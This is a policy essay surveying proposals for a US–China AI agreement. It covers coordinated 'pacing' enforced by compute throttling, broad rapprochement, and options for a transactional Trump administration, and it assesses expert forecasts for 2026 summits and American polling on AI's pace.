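*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) defines "pacing" as choosing how fast AI advances. Unlike a pause, pacing would let development continue and speed up again once security had improved. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges both governments to discuss the idea, and quotes the AI developer Anthropic in favour of "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

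Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to seek a mutual agreement by threatening to "throttle" China's AI, which would mean cutting off chips and rented computing power. The United States could also put pressure on China through other trade.

A deal would require both countries to develop AI more slowly than they could and to accept some form of inspection. The United States would also have to let its lead shrink. Suppose American companies have 100 units of compute, Chinese companies have 20, and a common ceiling starts at 120 and rises by a quarter each year. If China doubled its compute every year, it would reach the ceiling in the fourth year. In return, China would give up the chance to overtake the United States.

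**Why China might accept.** Suppose that racing freely is worth 6 points to China and that being throttled by Washington would reduce that by 4. If Beijing expects a 60% chance that Washington will carry out its threat to throttle China, refusing a deal is worth 6 − (0.6 × 4), or 3.6 points. A deal that keeps China second might be worth 3 points and a deal with a common ceiling 5, before subtracting for the risk that Washington throttles China anyway.

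| Chance that Washington holds back if China complies | Value of a deal that keeps China second | Value of a deal with a common ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 |

Only one of the four results is better than 3.6. In this example, the threat works if Washington offers China a chance to catch up and convinces it that compliance will bring relief. Domestic disputes have changed American chip rules so often that Beijing may doubt relief would follow, which is the case in the lower row.

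If China breached an agreement, the punishment would have to start quickly. A ban on chip sales would work slowly because China would keep the chips it already had. Restricting rented computing power would work faster, since American rules could make suppliers abroad cut off Chinese customers. Under a sensible agreement, the response would begin with questions and an inspection, in case a company had broken the rules without its government's knowledge. Washington could then suspend rented access, and later stop chip sales and lift the ceiling on its own companies.

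China would also want a way to punish American breaches, and its controls on rare earths provide one. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, writes that these controls "spooked" Washington into a détente over technology. They weaken the American threat, because China could respond to American throttling by restricting rare earths. But once the two countries had a deal, each would have a means of enforcing it.

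Leicht expects governments to attempt pacing eventually, but complains that no one knows what it means or how to make it work. Trump is another obstacle. He has dismissed calls to slow AI and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

Opponents also say that pacing would let China win. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, replies that this fear misreads Beijing's capabilities, and compares it to the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. If he is right, American companies could slow down somewhat without losing their lead. But the gap on some benchmarks has narrowed to a few percent, so they may not be able to do so for long.

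### Broad rapprochement

Robert Wright's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, published in NonZero, argues that narrow agreements will not be enough. It calls for close policy coordination, backed by deep economic, scientific and cultural ties, because AI threats cross borders easily. These ties would also create what Wright calls "organic transparency", informal knowledge of the other country that adds to official inspections.

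In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. He could notice this only because they had published openly before. His discovery helped persuade Stalin to build his own bomb, so knowing more about a rival does not always lead to restraint.

Dodge and Hochberg would object that Americans have tried engagement before and wrongly expected trade to liberalise China. Wright's plan does not depend on political change in China, but it needs time, because universities and companies would take years to rebuild their ties, while AI changes within months. Wright replies that a narrow dialogue can grow as the shared dangers become more obvious.

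Wright also describes a less trusting argument for an agreement, from Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk. Harris thinks Washington needs time to vet dangerous models before release, and that China will exploit any delay. He sees only two remedies: an enforceable treaty or "sub-threshold warfare" that disrupts China's AI industry. He calls verification "very hard" but still thinks a treaty may have to be considered. His support matters more politically than Wright's because few people would suspect him of trusting Beijing.

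### What a transactional president could carry out

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argued early in Trump's second term that his style might help negotiations with China. They thought an administration that cared less about spreading liberal values would quarrel less with Beijing and could make deals based on shared interests alone. They also noted that Trump had called AI "the rabbit that gets away", which suggested some concern about losing control of it.

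| Proposal | What Trump could do quickly | What he would still have to build |
|---|---|---|
| No arms control | Refuse limits | Steady enforcement of chip controls |
| Talk but sign nothing | Keep the dialogue going | A staff to follow up |
| Dialogue with maximum pressure | Tighten chip rules | Controls that he would not trade away |
| Chips for safety | License more chips | A way to check China's safety measures |
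| Shared dangers | Approve a short joint text | A staffed incident centre and a team of testing experts |
| Pacing | Threaten to throttle China | Inspections and rules for American companies |
| Broad rapprochement | Ease visas and change the tone | Exchanges that survive his presidency |

McGuire's plan looks suited to Trump because it relies on pressure, but it would require him to spend years turning down Chinese offers on chips. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues that Trump's "erratic, deal-driven approach" already makes it harder for American companies to compete with China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, contrasts transactional deals with robust enforcement of chip controls and considers a middle path more likely. A middle path would satisfy neither McGuire nor the supporters of chips for safety.

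Chips for safety is the most natural transactional deal because each leader could announce a gain at once. Pacing begins with the kind of threat Trump likes but then depends on inspectors and probably Congress. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require still more, including an executive council led by the United States and China, chip monitoring, restrictions on some AI research and permission for members to disrupt forbidden projects.

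Of the proposals that would change anything, cooperation on shared dangers best suits Trump's way of negotiating. The two presidents could approve a one-page text and leave the rest to a small team, though Trump has not yet built that team.

Brundage and Werner also suggest the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a precedent for more ambitious work. American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. In an AI version, experts from each country could count the chips in one of the other's data centres. Trump and Xi could announce it at a summit, and the experts would learn whether the methods worked before either country agreed to a limit.

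### How the experts' forecasts fared

Most experts expected little from the Washington summit in September. Kevin Allison of CEPA predicted "at best, a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks", and the summit produced a dialogue and an agreement to create an incident channel. His colleague James Lewis expected no big breakthroughs. Sankey (2026), in *Marking Time in U.S.-China Relations*, forecast small improvements and no grand bargain. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also warned against counting the two leaders out, so almost any outcome would have fit its forecast.

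Elly Rostoum, also of CEPA, saw little appetite in either country for working together on cybersecurity. The agreement on an incident channel suggests she was too pessimistic, but the channel does not yet appear to be working, so she may still prove right.

McGuire wrote in May that nuclear weapons were probably the only military field in which both countries would forgo the advantages of AI. According to Bessent, the Shenzhen summit in November produced an agreement on human involvement in major military decisions. That would contradict McGuire's claim, but only if the agreement is a real commitment. jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

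A change in Chinese statements matters for the next forecasts. jacquesthibs reports that on November 16 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI might endanger humanity by pursuing aims that people never intended. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, said that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on the subject. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

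The cautious forecasters did well overall. But their predictions were broad enough to fit almost any modest result, so their success is weak evidence of which proposal would work. It does count against the prediction that the personal bond between Trump and Xi would produce limits on AI this year.

### What Americans think of a deal

There appears to be no good poll on whether Americans want an AI agreement with China. The closest evidence is an AP-NORC survey from early October, cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026). It found that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast, 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow.

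Those figures suggest that some people favor restraint on AI, but they do not show support for a treaty. People who want slower AI development because of jobs or electricity use may still distrust Beijing. A better survey would ask whether people would accept limits if China accepted the same ones and inspectors could check compliance, then repeat the question without the inspections.

Senators' reactions to the planned talks in May did not follow party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, told Semafor that he supported a dialogue that could lead to "some kind of international agreement". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, did not "see the path right now" and doubted that China was trustworthy.
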